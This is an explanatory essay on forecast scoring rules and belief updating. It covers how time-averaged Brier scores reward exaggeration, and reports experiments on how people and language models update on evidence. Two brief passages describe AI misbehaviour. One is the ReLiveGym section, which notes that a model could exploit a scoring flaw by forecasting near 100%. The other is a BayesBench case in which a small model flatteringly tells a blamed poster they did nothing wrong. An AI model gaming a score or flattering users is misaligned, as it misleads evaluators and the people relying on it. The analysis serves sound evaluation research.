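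Because the penalty is squared, a forecaster who starts from the right forecast and moves half the right distance avoids three quarters of the penalty for not updating. Moving one and a half times the right distance also avoids three quarters of it, and moving twice the right distance scores the same as not updating. If Tetlock's hedgehogs always moved 19% of the right distance from a correct starting forecast, they would gain 34% of the accuracy available from the evidence, and his foxes, at 59%, would gain 83%.

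### Questions that can end early

Everything so far assumes that each day counts equally whatever the outcome. That fails when a question can resolve early and the score divides by the number of days it was actually open. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening on the first day, and otherwise won't happen, but the question stays open for ten days. If the event happens, the first day's forecast is the whole score. If it doesn't, the first day is only a tenth of the score, and the forecaster can report 0% for the other nine days. For a first-day report of *q*, the expected score is

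0.2(1 − q)² + 0.8 × q²/10.

The expected score is lowest when *q* is 0.2/0.28, or about 71%. A dishonest forecast of 71% has an expected score of 0.057, compared with 0.131 for an honest forecast of 20%.

In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) use a similar example to prove that such a score is not proper. An event has a 10% chance of happening two weeks after a question opens. If it happens, the question resolves as yes immediately; otherwise, the question runs for a year and resolves as no. They write out the expected score, as above, and find that reporting 74% for the first two weeks minimizes it.

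The general result is easiest to see in odds. If a forecast counts with weight *w*₁ when the event happens and *w*₀ when it doesn't, the best report is

reported odds = (w₁/w₀) × believed odds.

This has the same form as Bayes's rule, with the ratio of the weights in place of the likelihood ratio, so the forecaster scores best by reporting as if they had seen evidence that doesn't exist. In the ten-day example the ratio is 10, which turns odds of 1 to 4 into 10 to 4. In Sempere and Lawsen's example it is 26, which turns 1 to 9 into 26 to 9. The distortion has no limit. On a two-year question that could resolve as yes only on its first day, a forecaster who believes 1% should report 88%. (Sempere and Lawsen print 99.86% here because of an arithmetic error.) Replacing the Brier score with another proper rule doesn't help, because the weights have the same effect on all of them.

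Ordinary deadline questions have the flaw too. The event from the last section has a 1% chance of happening on each of 50 days, so the correct first forecast is 39.5%. If the score is divided by the number of days the question was open, the first-day forecast with the best expected score is 77%. After 25 days without the event, it is 28%, against a correct 22%, so most of the distortion is at the start. A forecaster who learned to maximise this score would start far too high and then fall predictably, and an evaluator might mistake this decline for a fault in updating.

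Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, used a score of this kind in 2021. Sempere and Lawsen point to its question on whether Prayut Chan-o-cha would cease to be prime minister of Thailand before 23 April 2021, on which the crowd's forecast was much too high at the beginning. They doubt that anyone inflated the forecast deliberately. People may have learned to forecast this way from the scores they got. One question can't establish that the scoring caused the high forecast, since the crowd may have had ordinary reasons to expect him to go.

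The flaw also affects some of the best-known evidence on human forecasting. The company Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it had reported the problem during the forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, but that other participants had voted against correcting it. Sempere and Lawsen still think the main results hold. In their examples, the flaw changes scores by 10% to 20%, while Good Judgment reported that its best forecasters beat the other research teams by 35% to 72%.

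### Forecasters who prefer early rewards

Forecasters can still gain by exaggerating under a proper score if they care when they receive it. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, consider a best-of-three match in which Alice has won the first game. If the games are even, she has a 75% chance of winning the match. She could win it in the second game, which would give the forecaster the reward early, but Bob can win only in the third. A forecaster who values a reward 20% more when it comes one game sooner gives extra weight to Alice's early win, and so does best by reporting 77%. Hoga and Lehmann note that the same thing happens with any weight that depends on the outcome. Here the weight comes from the forecaster's impatience, so changing the scoring formula alone won't remove it. A highly ranked forecaster quoted by Sempere and Lawsen described this incentive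 on a question about an antitrust lawsuit, writing that a yes would bring many points, while a no would probably come only after five years, when the points would no longer matter.

Hoga and Lehmann looked for the effect on Metaculus, which awards points soon after a question resolves. They compared 775 questions with a fixed resolution date, such as those about elections, with 798 about events that could happen at any time before a deadline. Events forecast at 25% happened 23.2% of the time on the fixed-date questions and 17.1% of the time on the others. They then compared how each of 202 active forecasters did on the two kinds of question, adjusting for differences in topic. In their fitted model, events that could happen early and did happen 70% of the time received an average forecast of 79%.

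The overestimate is well supported, but its cause is less certain. Hoga and Lehmann argue against an ordinary bias because the error reverses when a question asks whether something will *not* happen. But forecasters who sincerely expect the world to change faster than it does would show the same reversal, since they would overestimate the chance of change and underestimate the chance of no change. An experiment that varied only the date of payment could distinguish the two explanations.

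### Remedies and their costs

To fix this, Sempere and Lawsen divide the total score by the number of days the question was *scheduled* to be open. Each day then has a fixed weight, as if it were a separate question with its own proper score, so honest reporting is best every day. In the ten-day example, if the event happens on the first day, the other nine days now count as having no error. The honest 20% forecast has an expected score of 0.016, compared with 0.042 for the dishonest 71%.

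The drawback is that questions that resolve early count for less. On a ten-day question, someone who correctly predicted a surprise that happened on day one gets a tenth of the credit they would get for being right on all ten days. Sempere and Lawsen report that this confused new users of Metaculus so often that the site added an explanation to its help page. Early resolution also makes everyone's score look better, since a forecaster who said 50% on day one scores 0.025 if the event happens that day. Scores on this scale are comparable only between people who forecast the same questions over the same period. With a large set of questions, an evaluator can get nearly the same protection by averaging over all the forecast-days pooled together, because one early resolution hardly changes the total number of days.

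Impatience requires a different remedy, which is to pay every reward on a fixed date. Hoga and Lehmann prefer this because it is simple. Raising later rewards to compensate for the wait would require knowing how impatient each forecaster is, and correcting the forecasts afterwards would require knowing how much each one exaggerated. Paying nothing would remove the incentive to be accurate, and forecasters would still care about their reputation. But forecasters may stop caring about the score if the fixed date is far away, and a forecast for one date gives little information about when the event will happen. The delay is not a problem in a replay of past news, although an AI system that has to wait for its scores can't learn from them along the way.

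According to Sempere and Lawsen, Metaculus didn't have the early-resolution flaw in 2021. FutureSim's time-weighted formula divides by the number of days from opening to resolution, but Goel and colleagues show the models each question's resolution date in advance. A model that knows a question will close on 6 March, whatever the answer, also knows how much each day will count, so it has no reason to exaggerate. Their main results instead average the scores of the forecasts standing on each date.

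The flaw is more serious in *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), another test that replays past news. In one task, language models keep forecasts on 60 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and each question's score is averaged over the time it was visible. Only the 35 questions that resolved during the 31-day test count. This adds a second distortion, because a question with a deadline after the test ends will usually count only if the event happens early. A model that exploited this would forecast close to 100% on all such questions. Only a fifth of the 35 resolved as yes, so early events can't have made up much of the sample, but the incentive remains. Jin and colleagues also set the zero point of their scale at the score for always forecasting that one-fifth rate, which nobody could have known beforehand.

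### Missing forecasts

Few forecasters answer every question on its first day, so an evaluator has to decide how to score days without a forecast. If the average leaves those days out, the best strategy is to wait. Someone who joins the strike question on its last day and says 95% scores 0.0025, much better than anyone who risked a forecast in May. If those days count as zero error, a forecaster who says nothing scores as well as one who is certain and right.

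The choice of questions raises the same problem. Sempere and Lawsen show that a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.16 should skip every question whose true probability is between 20% and 80% to protect their average. Even if they forecast the exact probability, their expected score on such a question would be worse than 0.16.

One solution is to require forecasters to answer every question. Sempere and Lawsen also suggest filling each gap with the crowd's forecast until the forecaster gives their own. Forecasters then lose nothing by staying silent when they agree with the crowd, but they share its bad score when they leave a bad forecast uncorrected. However, this method doesn't reward anyone for forecasting first.

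Goel and colleagues let a model list several possible answers with a probability for each, and its score is one minus the sum of the squared errors. Higher scores are better, and a blank answer scores zero. In their example, a model that gives the Seattle Seahawks a 55% chance of winning the Super Bowl, and two other teams 25% and 10%, scores 0.725 when Seattle wins. Putting 100% on a wrong answer scores −1. An honest forecaster's expected score is the sum of the squares of the probabilities they believe. This can't be negative, so they never expect to score worse by answering than by leaving a blank. A model that scores below zero over many questions would have scored higher by leaving them all blank.

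Carrying old forecasts forward is also a choice about how to handle missing data. A person who interprets news well but updates once a month gets a poor score because most of their forecasts are out of date. The score is a fair measure of how far to trust the displayed forecast on an ordinary day, but not of how well the person judges evidence. For that, it is better to compare forecasts that people made on the same day.

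### Scores relative to other forecasters

Some questions are much harder than others, so many platforms subtract the score of other forecasters from each person's own. This doesn't change what an individual should report on a given day, since nobody controls the others' scores, but it rewards copying. Suppose two people forecast 20% and 60%, and a third, who knows nothing about the question, copies their average of 40%. If the event happens, the two score 0.64 and 0.16, an average of 0.40, and the copier scores 0.36. If it doesn't, they average 0.20 and the copier scores 0.16. The copier is ahead by 0.04 either way, which is the variance of the two forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen prove that copying the average always gives this kind of advantage when each score is compared with the average of the others' scores. Comparing each score with the score of the average forecast removes the advantage,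 because a copier then gets zero.

People who copy the crowd's forecast rarely come back to revise their own, so their old numbers stay in the average and slow its response to news. This makes the crowd a worse standard for judging a language model's updates. Goel and colleagues score competing models against the average of the others' scores and say that this encourages distinct forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen's argument implies that this scoring also rewards copying, and three copies of one model did drift towards their shared average.

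Relative scores also give forecasters a reason to withhold information. One of the top ten forecasters on Metaculus told Sempere and Lawsen that they had begun to comment less, especially in tournaments with prize money. If only the top few forecasters win prizes, reporting honest probabilities may not be the best strategy. In a simulated tournament with five questions and thirty opponents, a forecaster who knew the true distributions finished in the top three 13.5% of the time by reporting them and 17.3% by distorting two of them. The advantage of distorting them shrinks as the number of questions grows.

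### Reasons to delay or to stand firm

Forecasters who report more than once may also gain by holding back what they know. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (Ban, 2018) describes an expert who forecasts an unknown number on Sunday and again on Tuesday, with a public announcement on Monday. Each forecast is rewarded by how much it improves on the one before, as in some prediction markets. Every piece of information is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same unknown amount, so anyone who sees one of each can work out the number exactly. If the expert tells the truth on Sunday, there is a 50% chance that Monday's announcement will reveal the answer to everybody. If the expert says nothing on Sunday, the expert has a 75% chance of being the one to reveal it on Tuesday. Scoring every day's forecast weakens the incentive to wait, because staying silent lowers the expert's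 score each day, but the incentive remains whenever rivals can use what a forecaster reveals.

Ban's solution is to give less credit for later improvements. If the discount is steep enough, forecasters score best by immediately reporting what they know. Ban proves this under mild conditions, though not for cases like the example, where two pieces of information together reveal the answer. This discount doesn't cause the early-resolution flaw, because it depends on when someone makes a forecast, which they know at the time. The impatience Hoga and Lehmann describe depends instead on when the reward arrives, which may depend on the outcome. The drawback of discounting is that accuracy near the end has little effect on the score, even if that is when people use the forecast.

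Reputation can have the opposite effect and make people stand by an old forecast. *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision* (Lukyanov, 2026) models two experts who each report twice and whose pay depends on how able they appear once the outcome is known. An expert whose second piece of evidence contradicts the first can look good by sticking to the original answer, if it turns out to be right. Hearing that a colleague agreed makes this more tempting. Under certain conditions, the platform's best policy is to reveal some agreements and no disagreements until both experts have revised, so hearing nothing hints that the colleague disagreed. In one illustration, this policy yields only about three more correct decisions per thousand than telling the experts everything. The result depends on people wanting to seem competent, and rewarding accuracy directly reduces the temptation to stick to the original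 answer.

### What the average leaves out

A good time-averaged score may come from a good first forecast. If 80% was about right from the start, someone who begins there and never moves will usually beat someone who begins at 50% and updates sensibly. To see how much the later revisions helped, one can subtract the score each forecaster would have received by keeping their first forecast throughout. But this favours people who start badly, because they have more to correct. Goel and colleagues address this by giving several models the same starting forecasts and measuring how much each improves on them. This makes the comparison fairer, but it measures how well a model revises someone else's forecasts, which may differ from how well it revises its own.

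A long series also contains less evidence about a forecaster than its length suggests. A question that is open for 100 days produces 100 daily scores but only one outcome, and a lucky guess on the first day can improve all of them. Uncertainty about the average score therefore has to be calculated from the number of questions rather than the number of daily scores. Goel and colleagues do this by repeatedly drawing random samples of whole questions and measuring how much the average varies. Days on which everyone already knows the answer add near-perfect scores to the average, so they also move each resolution date back to the first day on which public evidence settled the question.

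The score also doesn't account for the difficulty of acting on a forecast that keeps changing. The forecaster who alternates between 60% and 100% has a better expected score than the one who stays at 50%, but a shipping firm that followed the alternating forecasts and diverted its cargo whenever the chance of a strike passed 75% would have to change its plans every day.

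## Experiments in which the correct update can be calculated

Luck affects every outcome, so scores can show whether someone uses evidence well only after many questions have resolved. Researchers can judge a single update if they create the evidence themselves. Suppose one bag holds 70% red poker chips and 30% blue, and another holds 30% red and 70% blue. An experimenter tosses a coin to choose a bag, then repeatedly draws a chip, shows it and puts it back. After each draw, the participant gives the probability that the chips come from the mostly red bag. Drawing a red chip is 7/3 times as likely from that bag as from the other, and drawing a blue chip is 3/7 times as likely, so each blue chip cancels one red. After a single red chip, the correct answer is 70%. After eight reds and four blues, the odds in favor of the mostly red bag are (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, so the correct answer is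 about 97%.

The psychologist Ward Edwards and his colleagues ran experiments of this kind in the 1960s. Participants usually shifted their estimates towards the right bag, but by too little. Edwards called this underreaction "conservatism". A lack of rewards for accuracy can't fully explain it. An early experiment by Phillips and Edwards offered no such rewards, but Augenblick and colleagues did and still found underreaction to strong evidence. They cite a 2019 survey by Benjamin, which covers about 500 experimental groups in 21 papers and concludes that underreaction is far more common than overreaction.

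However, in that survey's experiments where participants saw one signal, the signal pointed to the right answer at least 60% of the time. Much everyday news is weaker than that, and nobody had checked whether conservatism extended to such weak signals.

### Weak and strong signals

Augenblick and colleagues ran an experiment in 2021 with 500 people recruited online. A computer chose between a green deck and a purple deck with equal probability and showed the participant one card from it. In the main version, the share of diamonds in one deck equaled the share of spades in the other, so the card's suit was evidence about which deck it came from. The decks held 337 or 1,665 cards, which made the proportions hard to work out at a glance. The experiment used sixteen signal strengths, at which the card indicated the correct deck between 50.5% and 95.3% of the time. Each person played twelve rounds,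 and a few won bonuses that depended on their accuracy.

Nearly everyone moved in the right direction, and they moved further for stronger signals, but the differences were too small. Participants treated the weakest signals as more than twice as strong as they were and the strongest as about two thirds as strong. The crossover came at signals that are right 64% of the time. If *S* is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, the curve that best fits the answers is

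perceived strength = 0.88 × *S*^0.76.

The last column of this table gives the forecasts that the curve implies.

| Likelihood ratio | Correct forecast | Forecast implied by the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 50.5% | 51.1% |
| 1.2 | 55% | 56.5% |
| 1.8 | 64% | 64% |
| 4 | 80% | 76% |
| 19 | 95% | 88% |

The overreaction to one weak signal is tiny in percentage points, but it matters when there are many weak signals. Suppose a forecaster overreacts in this way to every signal that is right 55% of the time. After seeing ten more signals for one side than for the other, they will forecast 93% when the correct forecast is 88%. But Augenblick and colleagues also showed people three cards at once, and people reacted less to them than to a single card of the same total strength. These errors partly offset each other, and the experiment doesn't show which would be larger over a long series.

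Augenblick and colleagues attribute the main pattern to uncertainty about the strength of the signal. A participant who sees a spade knows that it favours the deck with more spades, but has only a rough idea of how much. It is sensible to adjust a rough estimate towards the strength one expects of a typical signal, which makes weak signals seem stronger and strong ones weaker. As this explanation predicts, the pattern was more pronounced among people whose answers were more erratic and among those who scored lower on a short reasoning test, and it shrank with practice. The effect of practice suggests that some of the pattern may come from the task being unfamiliar.

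A second experiment, with another 500 people in 2024, used starting probabilities of 25%, 33% and 50%. Augenblick and colleagues found the same pattern, and participants gave the starting probability almost exactly its proper weight. In another part of the first experiment, participants could pay to see cards. They bought too many weak signals and too few strong ones, so misjudging the strength of evidence can also affect which evidence people look for.

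### Irrelevant details

Unlike a card, a news report surrounds the important facts with background and colour. In *Fooling Yourself*, Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026) tested how irrelevant details affect a forecast. They told participants in a laboratory in Siena about a series of thefts with two suspects. In each of ten rounds, participants received a clue that they knew had a 45% chance of pointing to the guilty suspect, a 30% chance of pointing to the innocent one, and a 25% chance of mentioning neither. A clue against a suspect therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and a clue that mentions neither should not change the forecast.

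Some participants got the same problem as an abstract puzzle about two urns, with white balls as the irrelevant events. Others got the theft story, but with each irrelevant clue replaced by a message that there was no new information. Albertazzi and colleagues calculated each correct answer from the participant's own previous forecast, so that an early mistake didn't count again in later rounds.

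| Version | Participants | Changed their forecast after an irrelevant event | Average error after it | Best described as resetting to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urns | 139 | 64% | 10 points | 31% |
| Story with irrelevant clues | 128 | 76% | 14 points | 45% |
| Story with "no new information" | 112 | 62% | 5 points | 11% |

The last column gives the share of participants who used the informative clues roughly as Bayes's rule requires, allowing for some over- or underreaction, but tended to go back to 50% after an irrelevant clue. Going back to 50% discards everything learned so far. When four more clues point to one suspect than to the other, the forecast should be 84%, and someone who returns to 50% has to collect all that evidence again.

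People who read that there was no new information also changed their forecasts 62% of the time. Participants entered their answers on a continuous slider, so many of these changes may have been small slips. The difference in average error is better evidence, because it shows that the irrelevant clues caused larger changes. Both groups read about the same thefts, so the story alone didn't cause the larger changes.

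In the formula that Augenblick and Rabin use for biased updating, a complete reset is base-rate neglect with an α of zero. Participants kept most of the old evidence when they read that nothing new had arrived, so they weren't just forgetting it over time. People seem to set old items aside only when a new one arrives. The card experiment by Augenblick and colleagues couldn't have detected this, because everyone started at 50%. When shown an uninformative card, 96% answered exactly 50%, which is the answer that both ignoring the card and resetting would give.

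Albertazzi and colleagues simulated people who wait until they are 90% sure before acting, to see how resets would affect a decision. The median person needed 41 signals with resets at the rate observed in the story with irrelevant clues, and 29 with resets at the rate observed in the "no new information" version. A perfect Bayesian needed 28. When the simulated people waited until they were 95% sure, the numbers rose to 78, 45 and 42. Participants knew that the irrelevant clues were equally likely whoever was guilty, so labelling a detail as irrelevant may not be enough to stop it affecting a forecast.

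### Language models and a biased coin

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) adapted Edwards's design to language models. The study tested seven models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). All seven are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the results are better evidence of how updating changes with model size than of what current systems can do.

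In the simplest task, the model sees 100 coin flips, one per message, and has to predict the next flip each time. The coin lands heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. The correct probability of heads after *k* heads in *n* flips is again (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The model answers A or B, and Samanta and colleagues record the probability it gives each letter before it answers. They ask every question twice, with the letters swapped the second time, and average the results, which cancels any preference for one letter. The error at each step is the distance between this average and the correct probability.

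The models usually moved in the right direction, and the larger ones distinguished the three coins more clearly. But the smaller models tended to stay too close to 50%, while the larger ones often went much too close to 0% or 100%.

The larger models' overreaction may partly come from how the question is asked. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the best single guess is heads on every flip. A model that understands this should answer with the letter for heads every time, so its probability for that letter will be close to 100% even if it would put the chance of heads at 75%. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that letter probabilities do not directly measure belief and can depend on the question's format. Asking the models for a percentage would help separate overreaction from confident guessing.

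The error also depended on how the flips were grouped into messages. For the smallest Qwen model, the average error was 26 points when the flips came one per message, 15 points when they came in groups of ten, and 18 points when all 100 came in one message. The evidence was the same each time, so much of the error in the one-per-message version came from the format. This gap was smaller in larger models. Samanta and colleagues also discuss an earlier study by Gupta and others, in which models came close to the correct probabilities after enough flips and the remaining error came mostly from a wrong starting point. They conclude that models can update correctly, but that whether they do depends heavily on the circumstances.

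### Learning about a person and predicting what they will do

The second task in BayesBench tests learning about a hidden cause separately from predicting what it will produce. A model reads 50 film ratings by an unknown user, one at a time, with labels in place of the titles. It also has a description of four types of user, including each type's average rating for each of the 50 films. After each rating, it has to say which type the user is and how they would rate another film that isn't in the description. Samanta and colleagues built the four types from real ratings, so they can calculate the correct probabilities for both questions.

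The error is the percentage of probability that would have to move between answers to make the model's forecast correct. Zero is a perfect match and 100 is the worst possible score.

| Model | Error about the user's type | Error about the next rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 61 | 28 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 45 | 53 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 61 | 37 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 47 | 66 |

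Larger models were better at identifying the user's type but worse at giving probabilities for the next rating. Samanta and colleagues interpret this as a failure to use what the model has learned. In support of this, several models predicted ratings somewhat better when the question restated the type they had judged most likely.

Larger models may also be more certain about everything, which could produce the same table. After many ratings, one type is usually much more likely than the others, so a confident answer about the type is close to correct. But people of the same type still rate a film differently, so the correct forecast for a rating is spread over several possibilities, and a confident answer is far from it. As with the coin, the models may put most of the probability on the best single guess because they have to choose one letter. Some error was also unavoidable, because the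 correct forecast used each type's full range of ratings, including those for the extra film, while the models had only averages for the other 50 films.

### Taking part in the conversation

The last two tasks in BayesBench use ordinary language instead of numbers. One uses 100 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The other uses 100 medical cases in which the model must judge how urgently the patient needs care. Nobody can calculate the correct probability after each message, but Samanta and colleagues know the forum's verdict on each post and the labelled urgency of each case. They can also check whether the same facts lead to different answers when the model receives them differently.

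In the passive version, the model reads the facts one by one and replies only with neutral acknowledgments. In the active version, a second model plays the poster or the patient, and the tested model acts as their adviser. On the Reddit posts, models gave a lower probability that the poster was in the wrong in the active version than in the passive one. The effect was strongest early on, when the facts were still ambiguous. Larger models corrected much of it as more evidence arrived, but it tended to persist in smaller ones.

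This bias made the final forecasts worse when the poster was in the wrong and better when they weren't. For most models, the average error across both kinds of case hardly changed, so an evaluator who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed the bias. In the medical task, the active version lowered the final probability of the correct urgency level in five of the seven models, by between 5 and 17 points. The two largest models showed no clear change.

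A model's own replies may contribute to the bias. In one case where the forum blamed the poster, a small Llama model told the poster they hadn't done anything wrong. That reply stayed in the conversation, so the model read it before making its next forecast. But the active version also changed the wording of the facts, because the second model rewrote them in the user's voice. An experiment that kept the user's messages the same and removed only the model's replies could separate these causes.

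### The order of the evidence

Bayes's rule multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence in turn, so the order of the evidence doesn't affect the result. If one witness's testimony multiplies the odds of guilt by 8 and another's halves them, the odds end up four times as high whoever speaks first. An evaluator can therefore test a system even without knowing the likelihood ratios, by presenting the same evidence in two orders and checking whether the final forecasts agree.

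In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran this test with trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. They split each trial into pieces of evidence and presented them in three rounds to six language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model acted as the court and decided in every round whether to convict. The evidence most favourable to conviction came first in one version and last in the other.

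Cheng and colleagues report that all six models convicted more often when the strongest evidence of guilt came first, even when instructed to follow Bayes's rule. The order effect can be measured only in the final round, because in earlier rounds the models have seen different evidence in the two versions. The researchers suggest that the models discount later evidence that contradicts a conclusion they have reached. Deciding in every round may strengthen this tendency, and asking for a single verdict at the end would test that.

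Conviction rates don't show how much the order of the evidence changed the models' probabilities of guilt. If a model convicts above some threshold, a change of two or three percentage points can reverse the verdict in a close case but not in a clear one. For trials in which the pieces of evidence were roughly independent, Cheng and colleagues also compared the models' probabilities with approximations of the correct ones. The larger models' probabilities were moderately correlated with these approximations, and the smaller models' less so. This comparison is less reliable than the order test because it depends on another language model's estimates of the strength of each piece of evidence, although human raters largely agreed with them. Errors in those estimates would make the calculated probabilities wrong, but they wouldn't affect the order test, because a Bayesian would reach the same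 conclusion from the same evidence in any order.

### Updating over a long interaction

A model may update well at first and become less reliable as evidence accumulates. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) studied this in repeated games. In each round, the model and an opponent choose between two actions at the same time. The opponent picks each action with a fixed probability that the model doesn't know, so each round provides evidence about that probability, like a flip of a biased coin.

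Sobotka and colleagues asked the models to estimate the opponent's strategy. They also tried to read these estimates from the models' internal activity by training a probe, a simple statistical tool, to predict the opponent's true strategy from that activity. Across this and other games, the probe's estimates were more accurate than the stated ones in four of five comparisons.

The internal estimates still gave too much weight to the first and most recent rounds, and their updates departed further from Bayes's rule as a long game went on. Sobotka and colleagues list underreaction over time among the weaknesses users should expect. The models always had the full history, which was short compared with what they can process, so a lack of room for the evidence doesn't explain the decline.

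A model should change its estimates less as a game goes on, because each new round should matter less as the record grows. It underreacts only if its changes shrink faster than they should. How much of the decline a user would notice is also unclear, because the finding is about estimates extracted by a probe, and the user sees only what the model writes. Either way, a test that stops after a few rounds can't detect a problem that develops later.

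### Training models to update

If a correct answer can be calculated, it can also serve as a training target. Samanta and colleagues mention that Qiu and others trained language models on the behaviour of an ideal Bayesian assistant, a method called "Bayesian teaching". The trained models made better recommendations over a series of interactions. But Qiu and others mainly measured how often a model agreed with the ideal assistant's choices, and a model can choose the right item without having the right probabilities. For example, if the correct probability that a user prefers one flight is 60%, a model that estimates it at 95% will recommend the same flight.

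Cheng and colleagues wanted models that could imitate different kinds of people, so they trained three small models to follow several updating rules, including Bayes's rule and various biased ones. A model got a higher reward the closer its probability of guilt was to the one the rule prescribed. They then tested the models on 150 cases that used three of the biased rules. In about a third of these, the bias was weaker than in the training examples for that rule, and in the rest it was within the training range. The average error fell from 24 to 18 points for Llama, from 27 to 17 for Qwen and from 28 to 23 for Mistral.

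In a harder test, the researchers trained the models only on the formula with α and β and then asked them to follow other rules. The average error fell from 28 to 23 points for Llama and from 26 to 18 for Mistral, but Qwen's improvement of less than two points was within the margin of error. The training transferred best to Bayes's rule, a special case of that formula, and worst to a rule for motivated reasoning, which has a different structure.

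These results show that training can make a model better at following an updating rule, and that some of the improvement carries over to similar rules. They don't show that it carries over to new subjects, since every test used the same courtroom game. Average errors of 17 to 23 points are also too large for most forecasting. Cheng and colleagues found that larger models could already follow most of the rules when the instructions described them, so larger models may need less such training.

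### From urns to news

The tasks in these experiments differ too much to support the conclusion that people underreact to strong evidence while large language models overreact to it. In the card experiment there were only two possible decks, and people gave percentages and could earn money for accuracy. In BayesBench the coin could have any bias, and the models chose a letter. The order effects are also hard to compare, because the courtroom experiment didn't show people the same trials in both orders. A fair comparison would give people and models the same evidence and ask both for a percentage.

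Even among people, results from experiments with bags and decks may not apply to forecasts. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2024) compared two tasks that used the same information. Participants underreacted when they had to infer a hidden state, such as which bag the chips come from, and overreacted when they had to forecast an outcome, such as the next chip. Fan and colleagues attribute most of the difference to participants using different mental shortcuts in the two tasks.

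The bags of chips show how a shortcut could have this effect. After one red chip, the correct probability of the mostly red bag is 70%, and the correct probability that the next chip is red is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. A cautious participant might underreact and give the mostly red bag a probability of only 60%. If they then assume that this is the bag because it is more likely, they will overreact and forecast a 70% chance of another red chip. Similarly, someone might be too slow to conclude that the dockworkers' union is determined to strike, but then forecast the strike as if its determination were certain.

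The crossover at 64% may not carry over to news either. According to Augenblick and colleagues, people adjust their estimates of a signal's strength towards that of a typical signal, and what seems typical probably differs between a deck of cards and a newspaper. Complexity may matter too. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) proposes a model of limited attention that predicts overreaction in complex environments, and most news is more complex than a draw from an urn.

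Some evidence suggests that the general pattern extends to more natural material. Augenblick and colleagues asked 500 basketball fans to estimate one team's chances of winning an imaginary professional game as the score changed. The fans received no likelihood ratios and had to rely on what they knew about basketball. A basket that gives a team the lead is weak evidence in the first quarter and strong evidence near the end. On average, the fans overreacted to it early in the game and underreacted to it late, and the change came in the third quarter.

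The basketball experiment was possible because a statistical model, built from data on real games, could estimate how much each basket should change the forecast. A forecaster who reads that negotiations at a port have collapsed has no such model, and must decide what the report means before applying Bayes's rule. Urn experiments test only whether the forecaster applies the rule correctly. A language model that overreacts to coin flips could therefore underreact to real news if it fails to recognise which reports are important.

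## How people revise forecasts in tournaments and markets

Researchers studying how people revise forecasts in response to real news need many forecasts on real questions, and outcomes to score them against. Most of this evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock. It won the forecasting tournament that IARPA, the US intelligence research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for events such as Angela Merkel winning the 2013 German election, and could revise them at any time. They made over a million forecasts, according to Scientific American's *How the Best Forecasters Predict Events Such as Election Outcomes*.

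Each of the four seasons lasted nine or ten months and had over 100 questions. Volunteers earned a gift certificate worth $150 or $250 for forecasting on at least 25 questions, however accurate they were. Accurate forecasters gained only status, through a leaderboard and the title of superforecaster for the top 2%. The project measured accuracy with time-averaged Brier scores. It randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams.

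### The habits of accurate forecasters

Atanasov and colleagues studied over 400,000 of these forecasts, on 481 questions that were typically open for about three months. Their main analysis covers 515 people who worked alone and revised their forecasts on at least ten questions. It measures three habits. Frequency is the number of forecasts a person makes per question, counting the first but not repeats. Size is the average change in percentage points, ignoring direction. Confirmation is the share of forecasts in which someone enters the same number again. Leaving a forecast in place without re-entering it doesn't count, so Marta would have a high confirmation rate if she entered 67% every week, and a rate of zero if she entered it once and never came back.

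The average person made two forecasts per question and changed their forecast by 20 points at a time, and 19% of their forecasts were confirmations. To test whether these habits predict accuracy, Atanasov and colleagues randomly split each person's questions into two halves, measured the habits in one half and scored the forecasts in the other, repeating this for 50 splits. The habits were very stable, with correlations between a person's two halves of 0.98 for frequency, 0.83 for confirmation and 0.79 for size, compared with 0.75 for accuracy.

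The next table shows the scores their statistical model predicts for an untrained forecaster who is one standard deviation below or above average on one habit and average on the other two. The scores are on Brier's original scale from 0 to 2, where always saying 50% scores 0.5. Someone average on all three habits would score 0.36.

| Habit | Below average | Above average |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts per question | 1.1, scoring 0.39 | 2.8, scoring 0.33 |
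| Average size of a change | 10 points, scoring 0.33 | 31 points, scoring 0.39 |
| Share of confirmations | 1%, scoring 0.35 | 37%, scoring 0.37 |

People who made small, frequent changes to their forecasts scored 0.29, while those who made large, rare ones scored 0.43 (lower is better). Better calibration explains only 0.02 of this difference. The other 0.12 comes from better discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

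Superforecasters followed the same pattern more strongly, averaging 5.1 forecasts per question and changes of 11 points. Among superforecasters, those who made smaller changes still tended to score better, but the link between frequent revision and better scores was weaker and could have been due to chance. Atanasov and colleagues suggest that extra revisions help people less when they already revise often.

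The size and frequency of forecast revisions are most useful for judging someone without a track record. When the statistical model also included a person's past accuracy, the link between revision size and accuracy fell by three quarters, and the link between revision frequency and accuracy fell by half.

### Do small steps cause accuracy?

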